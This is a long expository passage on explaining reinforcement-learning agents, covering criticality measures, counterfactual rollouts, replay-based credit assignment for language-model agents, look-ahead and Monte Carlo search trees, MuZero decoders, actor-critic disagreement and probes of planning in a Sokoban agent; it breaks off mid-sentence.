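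I(s) = max Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a)

The two can rank the same states in opposite orders. Here are two situations with five possible actions:

| Situation | Action values | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a drop | 7, 7, 7, 7, −13 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| At a narrow door | 7, −3, −3, −3, −3 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Best minus worst would suit a display of dangers because it picks out the drop, where one action is a disaster. For a display of situations that take skill, best minus average would be more suitable because it picks out the door, where most actions are wrong.

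*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the variance of the actions' values, which can miss a rare danger. The paper gives the example of a driver for whom most changes of speed or direction hardly matter but a sharp turn would hit a wall. If 99 actions are worth 7 and one is worth −13, the variance is only about 4, compared with 64 for the drop in the table. The paper suggests weighting each action by the policy's probability of taking it, but if the driver never turns sharply, that would remove the danger from the calculation.

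A state's criticality can also be measured from the policy's action probabilities alone. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) tried treating a state as critical when the policy strongly prefers a few actions, but found action values more reliable, partly because its training method rewarded randomness and the policy could exploit features of the environment to look more random than it was. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out that every state would count as critical under a deterministic policy. However, the scale of action values is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every gap between action values ten times as large. A fixed threshold can therefore select a few states for one agent and nearly all of them for another.

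Any errors in the agent's values carry over to all these measures. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines importance by the effect of acting differently. Its "true criticality" is the expected return under the policy minus the expected return if the next n actions are random. For a greedy policy with correct values and n = 1, this equals the best action value minus the average, because the expected return of a random action is the average of the action values. A larger n can reveal dangers that take several wrong moves to reach. For example, a robot two steps from a drop can recover from one bad step but not from two.

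A large gap also matters little if the agent rarely reaches the state. Lee compared the best policy with a shortest-path policy in a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. Following the second policy for one step reduced the expected return most, by 0.066, in a square next to the lava. But switching policies permanently on reaching that square lowered the expected return from the start by only 0.008, because the agent rarely got there. Switching in the square to the right of the start had the largest effect, a drop of 0.029.

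### Does beating every deviation make a decision important?

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole runs instead of single states. For each state, they multiply the gap between the best and worst values by a second term, then average the products over the run. They tried several second terms and preferred |V(s)/V(s_final)|, the ratio of the state's value to the last state's value, as a measure of closeness to the goal.

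They collected runs throughout the training of two agents. One played Lunar Lander, and the other played Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip up to a certain height as fast as possible. For each measure, they looked at the five highest-ranked runs:

| Measure | Acrobot: average steps | Lunar Lander: average reward | Lunar Lander: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best − worst alone | 70.0 | 117 | 1,000 |
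| Multiplied by the chosen action's lead over the average | 70.0 | 188 | 433 |
| Multiplied by closeness to the goal | 68.8 | 207 | 319 |

In Acrobot, the difference is about one step. In Lunar Lander, the best-minus-worst measure alone selected runs that lasted until the 1,000-step limit, while the preferred measure selected successful landings.

Clifford and colleagues then took the top run under each measure, forced a different action at every state along it and let the policy continue. Every deviation from the top run under their preferred measure took longer in Acrobot and earned less in Lunar Lander, but some deviations from the top run under best minus worst alone did better than the run itself. They conclude that their measure is better for identifying and explaining optimal behaviour.

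The test shows that the measure can find good runs, but not that it finds important decisions. The procedure shortlists the highest-ranked runs and picks the one with the best outcome. A run picked for its outcome is likely to beat its own deviations, whatever measure produced the shortlist. The obvious control would be to pick the run with the highest reward from the whole collection, without measuring importance.

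Even a perfect run may contain no important decisions. If every deviation in Acrobot added exactly one step, the run would pass the test although no choice mattered more than any other. A bad run may be bad because of a single mistake. An explanation should point out that mistake, but the run would fail the test because correcting it improves the result.

The closeness term has another problem in Acrobot. The agent loses a point at every step, so the values are negative and furthest from zero at the start. If the critic is roughly accurate, the absolute ratio is largest far from the goal, when it should be largest near it.

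The comparison also mixes the effect of an action with luck and with changes in the policy. The original run was a single, unusually good one, and it may have come from an earlier version of the agent than the one that continued after the deviation. Replaying the original action from the same states, with the same policy continuing, would separate these effects. To test the measure itself, researchers could score individual states within a run and check whether deviations do more harm where the score is higher. Clifford and colleagues suggest that future work look for critical states within a single run, since the runs of a fully trained agent are nearly all equally good.

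### Drawing the chosen and the alternative outcome together

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which draws the outcomes of both the chosen action and an alternative, so people can see what the alternative would have looked like, which numbers don't show. The paper's example is a simulated highway where the agent drives a green car among blue ones and can speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. At every step of a run, the program makes the agent take its second-best action, lets the policy drive on, records the result and restores the state. A red rectangle marks where the car would have been. It starts on top of the green car and moves away as the two paths separate.

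Saulières lists other ways to obtain the alternative path, including a user's question, an evolutionary algorithm and dynamic programming. The second-best action is a natural choice because the agent would most likely have taken it instead. But next to the drop in the table above, the second-best action is as good as the best, so the display would show two safe paths and not the danger. The program can instead use the worst action or one the user picks.

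The picture also depends on how many steps it covers. Amitai and colleagues used seven. With too few, the cars have hardly separated, and with too many, the result depends increasingly on later decisions. COViz forces only one action, so an agent that prefers the right-hand lane may leave it and come straight back. To show what would happen if the car stayed in the other lane, the program would have to force several actions in a row.

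To choose which pairs of paths to include in a summary, COViz compares the values of the states they reach after k steps:

Im(s) = |V(s_chosen) − V(s_alternative)|

This is only part of the difference between the actions. The full gap also contains the rewards collected on the way:

Q(chosen) − Q(alternative) = expected difference in the first k rewards + γᵏ × expected difference in the final state values

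The first k rewards are discounted too. If LONG and SHORT lead to the same depot within k steps, the final states have the same value and the importance is 0, although LONG is worth 1 more. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a pair in which the alternative ends up better can score as highly as one in which it ends up worse. A summary of an agent's mistakes would need the sign to tell these cases apart.

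The program follows one alternative path from each state, so a crash in the picture may be typical or rare. Drawing several faint paths, or stating in a caption the share of runs that ended in a crash, would let viewers tell which. In user studies, people understood the agents' preferences better when they saw both COViz and reward bars than when they saw only one.

### Replaying the decisions of language-model agents

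A language model can also act as an agent. Its actions may be tokens (words or pieces of words) or whole tool calls, such as a command that edits a file or searches a database. The possible tool calls are practically unlimited, so a program can't try each one and has to sample a few. Several methods from 2026 restore a saved state, substitute another decision and compare the outcomes. Most were built for training, to work out which decisions deserve credit for a success, and not to explain decisions to people.

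In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents to fix software bugs. Their program selects up to four decisions in each run, favouring those where the model was uncertain or about to change something. For each decision, it restores the files and the conversation to that point, samples a different tool call and lets the model finish. Each run scores 1 if its final code passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and the difference between the original and new runs' scores is the credit for the original decision. After this training, a model with 14 billion parameters solved 41.7% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training for the same length of time on the same hardware.

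One pair of runs is enough for training, where errors average out over thousands of decisions, but not for explaining a single decision. If the original action succeeds 70% of the time and the alternative 65%, the worse action will do better in about 20% of pairs, the better one in 25%, and the two will tie in the rest. The alternative may also be a poor one. Among 20,000 alternatives that Li and colleagues logged, 12% were immediately invalid, and doing better than an invalid command is little evidence that the original action was good. They caution that their diagnostics don't prove that individual steps caused the results.

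Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, apply replay to agents that answer questions by searching, reading and checking sources. To save computation, their method predicts the credit d for every decision and replays only some of them, each with a known probability q. If a replay gives a difference D, the credit becomes

d + (D − d)/q

This estimate is right on average, but individual values can be far off. With a prediction of 0.1, a replay result of 1 and a probability of 0.05, the estimated credit is 18.1, although the true value can't exceed 1. In a test environment where the researchers could compute the exact credits, replay reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. The researchers stress that the credit depends on the alternatives offered and on the policy that finishes both runs, so it never shows that an action was necessary.

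*ToolAnchor* (2026) is also used for training. It replaces one thought and tool call in a failed run, and a student model continues from the new situation. Two other methods are closer to explanation. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces steps of a failed run and re-executes what follows to find changes that turn failure into success. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well models diagnose other agents' failures in a simulated online shop. A model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action, and the original agent then continues from that point five times.

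As a control, Canale and Soulis also replay the agent's original action five times and subtract its success rate from the replacement's, because the agent sometimes recovers without help. Any explanation of this kind could use the same control. If the replacement succeeds in four runs out of five and the original in one, the repair scores 60 points instead of 80. With so few runs, the standard error of those 60 points is about 25. The best of 13 models averaged 51 points over 62 failures, but no difference between models was statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

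Replacing an action can fix the result without correcting the mistake that caused the failure. For example, if an agent reads an outdated refund policy early on and pays the wrong amount much later, replacing the payment fixes the result, but the agent has still read the wrong policy. A replacement written in words could also succeed by giving the agent advice, since the agent reads its own earlier actions. Canale and Soulis therefore remove free-text explanations from the replacement before running it.

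The comparison also depends on restoring the state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved alike. But they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved states left out the current position in the random number sequence. When that was also restored, all 24 matched. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only for success or failure would have missed the fault.

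## What does a look-ahead tree show about an agent that plans?

A planning agent uses its look-ahead tree when choosing an action, but it doesn't use a rollout tree this way. People who can read the look-ahead tree can check the agent's predictions one at a time and may find the one that led to a bad choice.

### How the Tug of War agent chooses

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent of this kind in Tug of War, the StarCraft II game described earlier. Each player has one base in the top lane and one in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, both players can buy buildings in one of the lanes, and each building produces one soldier per wave. The soldiers march and fight by themselves. Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If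 all the bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

Depending on its money, the agent may have anything from tens to tens of thousands of possible purchases. It chooses with the help of three learned components:

- The action ranker scores the possible purchases and keeps only the best few for each player.
- The transition model takes a state and a purchase by each player, and predicts the state at the next wave.
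- The value function estimates the agent's chance of winning from the last states in the tree, called the leaves.

The tree covers the next two waves, or one minute. For the first wave, it includes 20 of the agent's purchases and 10 of the enemy's, which makes 200 combinations. For the second wave, it includes 5 of the agent's purchases and 3 of the enemy's from each resulting state, so the full tree has 200 × 15 = 3,000 leaves.

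A rule called minimax carries the leaf values back to the root. It gives each of the agent's purchases the value of the enemy reply that is worst for the agent, and the agent takes the purchase with the highest value. This is pessimistic in Tug of War, because the players buy at the same time and the enemy can't see the purchase it is replying to. In rock-paper-scissors, minimax would score all three choices as certain losses, since each has a reply that beats it, even though a player who chooses at random wins as often as the opponent on average. A win probability in the tree is therefore for the worst case among the replies considered, and the agent may win more often.

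### A small tree

Suppose an agent can take action A or B, the enemy has two replies to each, and the tree is one step deep. The leaves show the agent's estimated chance of winning:

| Action | First reply | Second reply | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The agent chooses B. If it averaged the replies instead, A would score higher, at 0.65 to B's 0.575, so readers need to know the backup rule to see how the leaf values lead to the choice.

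Suppose someone inspects the state that gives A its value of 0.4 and finds that the transition model wrongly predicted the loss of some of the agent's soldiers. With the soldiers restored, the leaf is worth 0.8, so the minimax value of A rises to 0.8 and the agent should choose A.

Many errors would have no such effect. A's other leaf could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 without changing A's value, and B's 0.6 could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1 without changing B's. Even the error in the faulty leaf changes the decision only if the leaf's correct value is above 0.55. To find out whether an error affected a decision, one has to correct it and recompute the values up to the root.

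### What the developers found in lost games

Lam and colleagues built an interface that starts with a replay of the game. At each decision, a graph shows the estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 purchases at the root of the look-ahead tree, from best to worst. The user can then open the tree, which runs from left to right. At first it shows only the principal variation, the path in which both players make their best moves by the tree's estimates. The user can add the next-best purchase at any point, follow it to the end, and place two paths side by side.

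The tree shows each state as a small map with soldiers, buildings and a health bar for every base. It can do so because the agent plans with the same information in a simplified form. The agent divides each lane into four parts and counts the soldiers of each type in each part, but doesn't record the health of individual soldiers. The value function also splits the chance of winning by how the game would end. In one state, the tree gave the best purchase an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base.

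Three developers of the system and two designers of the agent used the interface together for about four hours over several sessions. They collected 13 games that the agent had lost, since these were likely to contain mistakes. They learned little from early decisions because almost every purchase had the same chance of winning, so they concentrated on states just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning and those where the estimates differed sharply from one purchase to the next.

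Several predictions broke the rules of the game. A base can't regain health, but in one path the agent's bottom base was almost destroyed at wave 39 and healthier at wave 40. In another, the enemy had two Immortals in a lane where it had no building to produce them. The transition model also failed to keep the lanes separate. When both players bought only in the top lane, their purchases still changed the predicted number of Marines in the bottom lane.

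Other faults were in the agent's value estimates. In one tree, the agent's bottom base had roughly zero health at wave 26, so the game should have been over. The search continued to wave 27 anyway, and the value function gave the agent some chance of winning from that impossible state. This raised the value of a losing path, which could then rank above a better one. In another tree, two nearly identical series of purchases led to similar states, but the agent predicted that it would destroy the enemy's top base in one and the bottom base in the other.

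Because a rule such as "health never rises" is easy to state, the team wrote a script to check six of the lost games for violations. In four of those games, shortly before losing, the agent had predicted that health would rise, sometimes by more than 10%.

That count doesn't show that the error caused the defeats. Lam and colleagues give no matching figure for games the agent won. They suspect that because the agent usually won, it had too little training with badly damaged bases. Bases tend to be badly damaged near the end of lost games, so the error could appear there even if it never changed a purchase. Correcting the health and recomputing the root values, as in the small tree, would show how often the error changed a purchase.

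The study shows that readable trees can expose faults that are invisible in the agent's moves, but not how many faults the team missed. The five people had also helped build the system, so controlled studies would have to test whether others can find such faults.

### When one Marine changes everything

In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues redesigned the interface for people who know the game but not the agent. Users follow a procedure adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews, writing down what they expected to happen, what happened and why. They begin with charts of the whole game, which show base health, the number of soldiers in each lane and the estimated win chances of the available purchases. They then watch a replay of a suspicious decision before opening the tree. Most of its branches start collapsed, each with a sentence stating, for example,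 that buying four Marines gives a 99.3% chance of winning.

The paper illustrates the tool with an imaginary user, Jane, who investigates a game that the trained agent lost. At decision 11, the enemy bought nine Marines in the bottom lane, but the agent had predicted a single Immortal. At the next decision, the agent bought in the top lane, although the threat was in the bottom lane. In its tree, most purchases, including several in the top lane, had an estimated 98% or 99% chance of winning, so the agent seems to have underestimated the danger. The health of its bottom base fell from decision 13 until the agent lost the game.

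The tree can help narrow down why the prediction at decision 11 failed. If buying nine Marines isn't among the enemy purchases in the tree, the ranker removed it. If it is, the agent considered it but rated another purchase as more dangerous.

At decision 13, the two highest-ranked purchases differed by only one Marine, but the tree gave the first a 98.7% chance of winning and the second 0.5%. Jane concludes that the transition model is too sensitive to Marines, but the value function could also be at fault. If the two paths lead to nearly the same predicted states, the value function must be assigning very different values to similar states. If the predicted states are far apart, the transition model is the more likely cause. The estimates could also be correct, since one Marine might decide the game, for example by saving a base that would otherwise fall. Forced-action rollouts in the real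 game would test this.

Jane isn't a participant in an experiment, so the scenario shows what the tool makes visible but not how well people use it.

### Visit counts and values in Monte Carlo trees

Minimax over a fixed number of options works for a shallow tree. Programs that play Go and similar games usually use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree unevenly and spends most of its time on promising moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the version in AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go without a handicap. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

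1. Start from the current position and move down the tree, each time taking the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus for exploration.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add new positions once the search has come that way often enough.
3. Evaluate the position there, half by the value network's estimate and half by the result of a quick simulated game.
4. Add the result to the average value of every move on the path and raise each move's visit count by 1.

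The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where N is the move's visit count and P is the probability a policy network assigns to the move. AlphaGo's policy network learned these probabilities from the games of strong human players.

Every move at the root has two numbers, a visit count and an average value. The search visits good moves more often, so the most visited move is usually also the one with the highest average value. When the two differ, the program normally plays the most visited move, as *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) notes. A chart that shows only the values can then make it look as if the agent rejected its best option.

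Visit counts and average values can favor different moves when the search finds a strong reply late, as *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes. Suppose move A has 800 visits and an average value of 0.60, and move B has 150 visits and an average of 0.55. The search then discovers a reply to A that makes every further visit worth only 0.20. After 115 more visits, A's average has fallen just below 0.55, but A has 915 visits and B still has 150. If time runs out at this point, the program plays A, although B has the higher average and A is worth only about 0.20 against the best reply. B would need 766 more visits to overtake A.

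Choosing by value would be better in that example, but it reintroduces the optimizer's curse, especially for moves with few visits. Silver and colleagues chose by visit counts because outliers affect them less. *DyRo-MCTS* (2025) tested both methods on scheduling jobs in a workshop and found that choosing by visits gave significantly better results, probably because rare high outcomes distorted the average values.

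Some programs use both visit counts and values to choose a move. The Crazyhouse program considers a move's value only if the move has enough visits. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) compares only the two most visited moves and raises the probability of the second if its value is higher. AlphaGo searched for longer when the most visited move didn't have the highest value.

Other agents pick a move at random, with probabilities proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the move's visit count and T is a temperature. With visit counts of 600, 300 and 100, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 0.25 gives 94%, 6% and 0.1%. A display of the tree should therefore show visit counts and values, along with the rule the agent uses to choose a move from them.

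### AlphaGo's published analysis

Silver and colleagues published an early display of this kind for one position in AlphaGo's informal game against the European champion, Fan Hui. A row of Go boards showed the same position with different numbers. One board had the value network's estimate for each next position. Two had the average values in the tree, one calculated only from the value network and the other only from simulated games. The others showed the policy network's probabilities, the share of simulations that began with each move, and the expected sequence of play. A circle marked the highest number on each board, so readers could see where the components agreed.

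Fan Hui didn't play the reply that AlphaGo had predicted, but said after the game that he preferred it to his own. His comment supports the program's evaluation of that move, though it is only one case.

On DeepMind's AlphaGo Teach website, the preferred move didn't always have the highest chance of winning. SiliconANGLE (2017) quoted DeepMind's explanation: the site had calculated each move's chance with a separate search of 10 million simulations, and these searches were partly random. The percentages therefore didn't come from one search that compared the moves with each other.

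### Explaining these trees in words

*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates short texts from the statistics of a search. The program works in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, and needs no knowledge of any particular game. In a position from Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, it reports that the chosen move had an estimated 54.04% chance of winning, and that another move had an estimate 0.02 percentage points higher but fewer visits.

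A position in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, shows how win estimates can mislead when they are averaged over few simulations. The chosen move had an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, but 95 other moves had higher estimates, the highest being 100%. The text attributes the choice to another statistic, which measures how well a move did whenever it occurred later in the simulations. The search spent 1,111 of its 4,671 simulations on the chosen move and an average of about 16 on each of the other 220 moves, so an estimate of 100% could come from one or two simulated wins. The text nevertheless calls 89 moves highly likely wins, while also describing the position as balanced.

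Some of the searches also record proven results. In Connect Four, one move's average after five visits was equivalent to a 60% chance of winning, but the search had proved that the move loses. In Breakthrough, a game in which players race to the other side of the board, a move with an average of 73% was a proven win. The averages still included simulations in which a player had missed the best continuation. When a result has been proved, a display should show it instead of the average.

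Another enhancement compares a move's value in this position with its average in all simulated positions. In a second Breakthrough position, the chosen move had an estimated 87% chance of winning, although three alternatives had much better averages. The chosen move had done well specifically as a reply to the opponent's last move. A learner can see from this that the move is strong because of the situation, but not what about the situation makes it strong.

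In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) let users ask questions in their own words. A language model works out which state and action the question is about. If the saved tree has too little information on that action, the planner runs more simulations from that point, and the language model then writes an answer from the results. The new branches can show that a neglected action was good or bad. They can't have influenced the original decision, so the answer should distinguish them from the branches the agent explored before deciding.

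In a test with 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ice, the system identified the right action for 15. Fifteen answers also passed every check for important information, but these checks tested only whether the answer mentioned it. The printed example shows why mentioning it isn't enough. According to that answer, the agent went left because the alternatives were riskier, and left had a risk of 58.4%. But the risk of going down is 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another, so down could be much safer or much riskier than left. The answer also leaves out one of the four possible actions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the omission and plan studies with users.

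### Actions that never enter the tree

A tree can look complete even though the agent has ruled out most of its options. If the Tug of War agent has 10,000 possible purchases, its tree contains 20 of them. The best purchase may be among the other 9,980, and a reader couldn't tell from the tree.

Pruning enemy replies can raise a minimax value but never lower it, because the worst of a smaller set can't be worse than before. If the ranker had dropped the reply worth 0.4 in the small tree, action A would have looked worth 0.9 and the agent would have chosen it. Pruning the agent's own options can only lower a state's value, because the best option may be gone.

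In Lam and colleagues' agent, the same network ranks the purchases and scores the leaves. If it wrongly rates a purchase as poor, the agent drops that purchase before the transition model can predict what would follow. A better prediction might have corrected the mistake. An interface could let users add a purchase to the tree, or at least show how many purchases the agent dropped.

Monte Carlo tree search can leave a move unexplored even though it remains in the tree. The exploration bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is its visit count. An unvisited move with a probability of 0.001 has the same bonus as a move with a probability of 0.4 and 399 visits. If their values are equal, the search won't try the unvisited move until the other has had about 400 visits. A low visit count may therefore mean that the move had poor values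 in the search, or only that the policy network gave it a low probability.

The tree also doesn't show how the networks produce their numbers. A reader can trace a choice to a leaf worth 0.5%, but can't see which features of the predicted state made the value so low. Tabatabai and colleagues deliberately leave out the networks' inner workings because they think users without AI expertise are unlikely to want them.

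### States that people can't read

Because the agent planned with states the developers understood, they could spot a base that regained health. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), plans with hidden states, which are lists of numbers that have no set meaning. One network turns the screen or board into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts the policy's probabilities and the value. Training improves the predictions of reward, policy and value, but does not require a hidden state to contain enough information to redraw the board.

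This makes sense for planning, because modeling details that don't affect rewards would waste the network's capacity. Bista points out that a model can be good for decisions even if it reproduces images badly, and that accurate images don't guarantee it has captured what matters for reward. But although a person can read the actions, visit counts and values in MuZero's tree, they can't check the states that join them against the rules.

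Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero agents together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into images. They used the decoder to draw a search tree for Gomoku. The images were accurate for legal positions but blurry for states that came after the game had ended or after an illegal move, such as placing a stone on an occupied point.

Continuing past the end of the game was a fault in the Tug of War tree, but MuZero does this by design. It rules out illegal moves only at the root, and it is trained to keep predicting the same result after a game ends. Guei and colleagues found that in Gomoku its values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. An impossible state in a MuZero tree is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision unless its value is also wrong.

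The images became less accurate further down the tree, especially for small moving objects in Atari games. The agents were trained to predict only five steps ahead. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) had similarly found that predicted hidden states can drift away from those the agent computes when it actually reaches the same point.

The agents still played well, partly because the search averages many values. In Go, the values of single distant states were often far too high or too low, but these errors partly cancelled out, so averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within limits. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' scores fell when the search used thousands of simulations, possibly because the errors built up. A bigger tree therefore gives readers more to inspect but doesn't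 always help the agent choose a better action.

A decoded image can also be wrong when the hidden state is right. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from states based on the real screen. The agent averaged 359 points, which would be hard without any information about the ball, so the state probably contained information that the decoder missed. Training with a decoder also changes the agent. The effect on play was small or mixed in the five games Guei and colleagues tested, but the decoded tree describes only the agent trained with the decoder.

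In *TreeQN and ATreeC*, Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) built the tree into the neural network. TreeQN predicts a hidden state for every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth and combines the rewards and values into action values. It learns all these parts together. It combines branches using a weighted average that favours the higher values, rather than minimax or a plain average. For branches worth 7, 6 and 5, this gives 6.58. The network then mixes this result with a direct estimate of the state's value.

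TreeQN scored higher than an ordinary DQN in eight of nine Atari games, so its tree structure was useful. But when Farquhar and colleagues inspected the trees, the agent frequently didn't go on to take the actions on the highest-scored branches. A display that presented such a branch as the agent's plan would therefore often be wrong about what the agent does next. It is normal for an agent that plans again at every step to change its plan sometimes, but TreeQN's branches also don't have to represent real futures, because training can use the tree in any way that improves the action values. The researchers tried to make the predicted hidden states match those from later real screens, but this didn't improve the scores in Seaquest, and they left it out of their later experiments.

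## Do these displays show how the policy reached its choice?

TreeQN's branches help determine its action even when they predict poorly. Many displays, by contrast, show correct numbers that the policy did not use to make its choice.

Suppose the delivery robot is a greedy Q-learner whose network estimates the value of LONG at 7, SHORT at 6 and LIFT at 8, so it takes the lift. Forced-action rollouts then show that the lift is worth only 5. A chart of the rollout averages is accurate, but it makes the robot's choice look inexplicable. A chart of the network's estimates explains the choice, because the robot took the lift when LIFT had the highest estimate. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action, so the chart of estimates is the faithful one, even though its bar for LIFT is wrong.

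### Where the numbers enter the decision

A greedy Q-learner picks the action with the highest Q-value, and the bars show those values. If a programmer lowers the output for LIFT from 8 to 6.9, the robot chooses LONG instead. Subtracting the same baseline from every bar keeps the chart faithful, since the ranking doesn't change. But if the chart averages several networks to reduce noise, it no longer shows the values behind the choice, because the robot uses only one of those networks.

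Even a bar that accurately shows an action's value doesn't explain how the agent arrived at that value. Two robots could both have a value of 8 for LIFT, one because its training data contained no breakdowns and the other because its camera misread an "out of order" sign. Breaking the value into reward components or feature predictions still leaves unexplained how the agent arrived at each of those.

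In an actor-critic agent, the policy network, called the actor, chooses actions without using the critic's estimates. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* how PPO uses those estimates only in training, to make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Deleting the critic after training would therefore not change how the agent behaves. The critic also changes throughout training, so the actor's action probabilities at the fork may result from estimates that the final critic no longer gives.

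The look-ahead tree is the computation a search agent uses to choose its action, except at the leaves, where a network supplies the values. To be faithful, a display has to use the results of the search, not the output of one of the networks inside it. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found that the policy and value networks of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns by playing itself, contradicted each other in many states, although the program played optimally. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) explains that the search masks these contradictions. A chart of either network alone could therefore favour a move that the program had good reason not to play. Grupen and colleagues reduced the contradictions by up to 76% with a different training method, so they aren't an unavoidable result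 of combining the two networks.

### When the actor and the critic disagree

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest example of an actor and a critic disagreeing. The researchers trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

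The researchers then examined the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The actor and the critic therefore seemed to have made the same mistake. To see whether they differed, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's output was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through.

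A chart computed from this critic would show moving right as worse than staying at the wall, so the agent would seem to act against its own preferences. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to give high values near the wall, and neither had learned about the coin. In the training levels, moving right, reaching the wall and getting the coin always happened together, so nobody could have told which of them the actor or the critic had learned.

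The wall test shows what can happen in a situation that never occurred in training, but not how often the two networks disagree in familiar states, where training has pushed the actor towards actions with positive advantages. More varied training also helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that random variation alone can fail to remove the fault. Methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, were more robust.

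Garcin and colleagues give a reason to expect differences between the two networks. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. It earns a reward for each correct decision to accept or reject a part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The actor only needs to know whether the current part is defective. The critic also has to know how many parts are left, because that affects the return. Garcin and colleagues then measured what the networks of PPO agents had learned in Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun. These are the changes when the actor and critic had separate networks instead of sharing one:

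| Information in the network | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic kept far more information than the actor about how a game unfolds and far less about the actions. A heat map of what influences the critic could therefore highlight details that the actor's network has discarded. The actor's network contained information about state values, but the measurement doesn't show whether the actor used it.

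A more accurate critic doesn't guarantee a better policy. Garcin and colleagues found that some extra training objectives improved the critic's predictions but could prevent the policy from becoming optimal. The critic affects the policy updates, which determine what data the agent collects.

### A hidden plan in a Sokoban agent

An agent without a search program might still plan inside its network. Researchers have looked for such plans in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent uses a network called DRC, whose memory is a grid that matches the board. The network updates this memory three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game's rules, yet it solves more puzzles when it has extra time before moving.

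Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read the network's memory. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity, or activations, as input. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another set predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board.

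When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from both ends, and the agent replaced some that ran into obstacles. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps at the start, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved during the wait.

This shows that the network contains information about its future moves, but not that it uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the memory in 200 levels where the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and in 200 more where it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the beginning of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control,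 they used random patterns of similar size:

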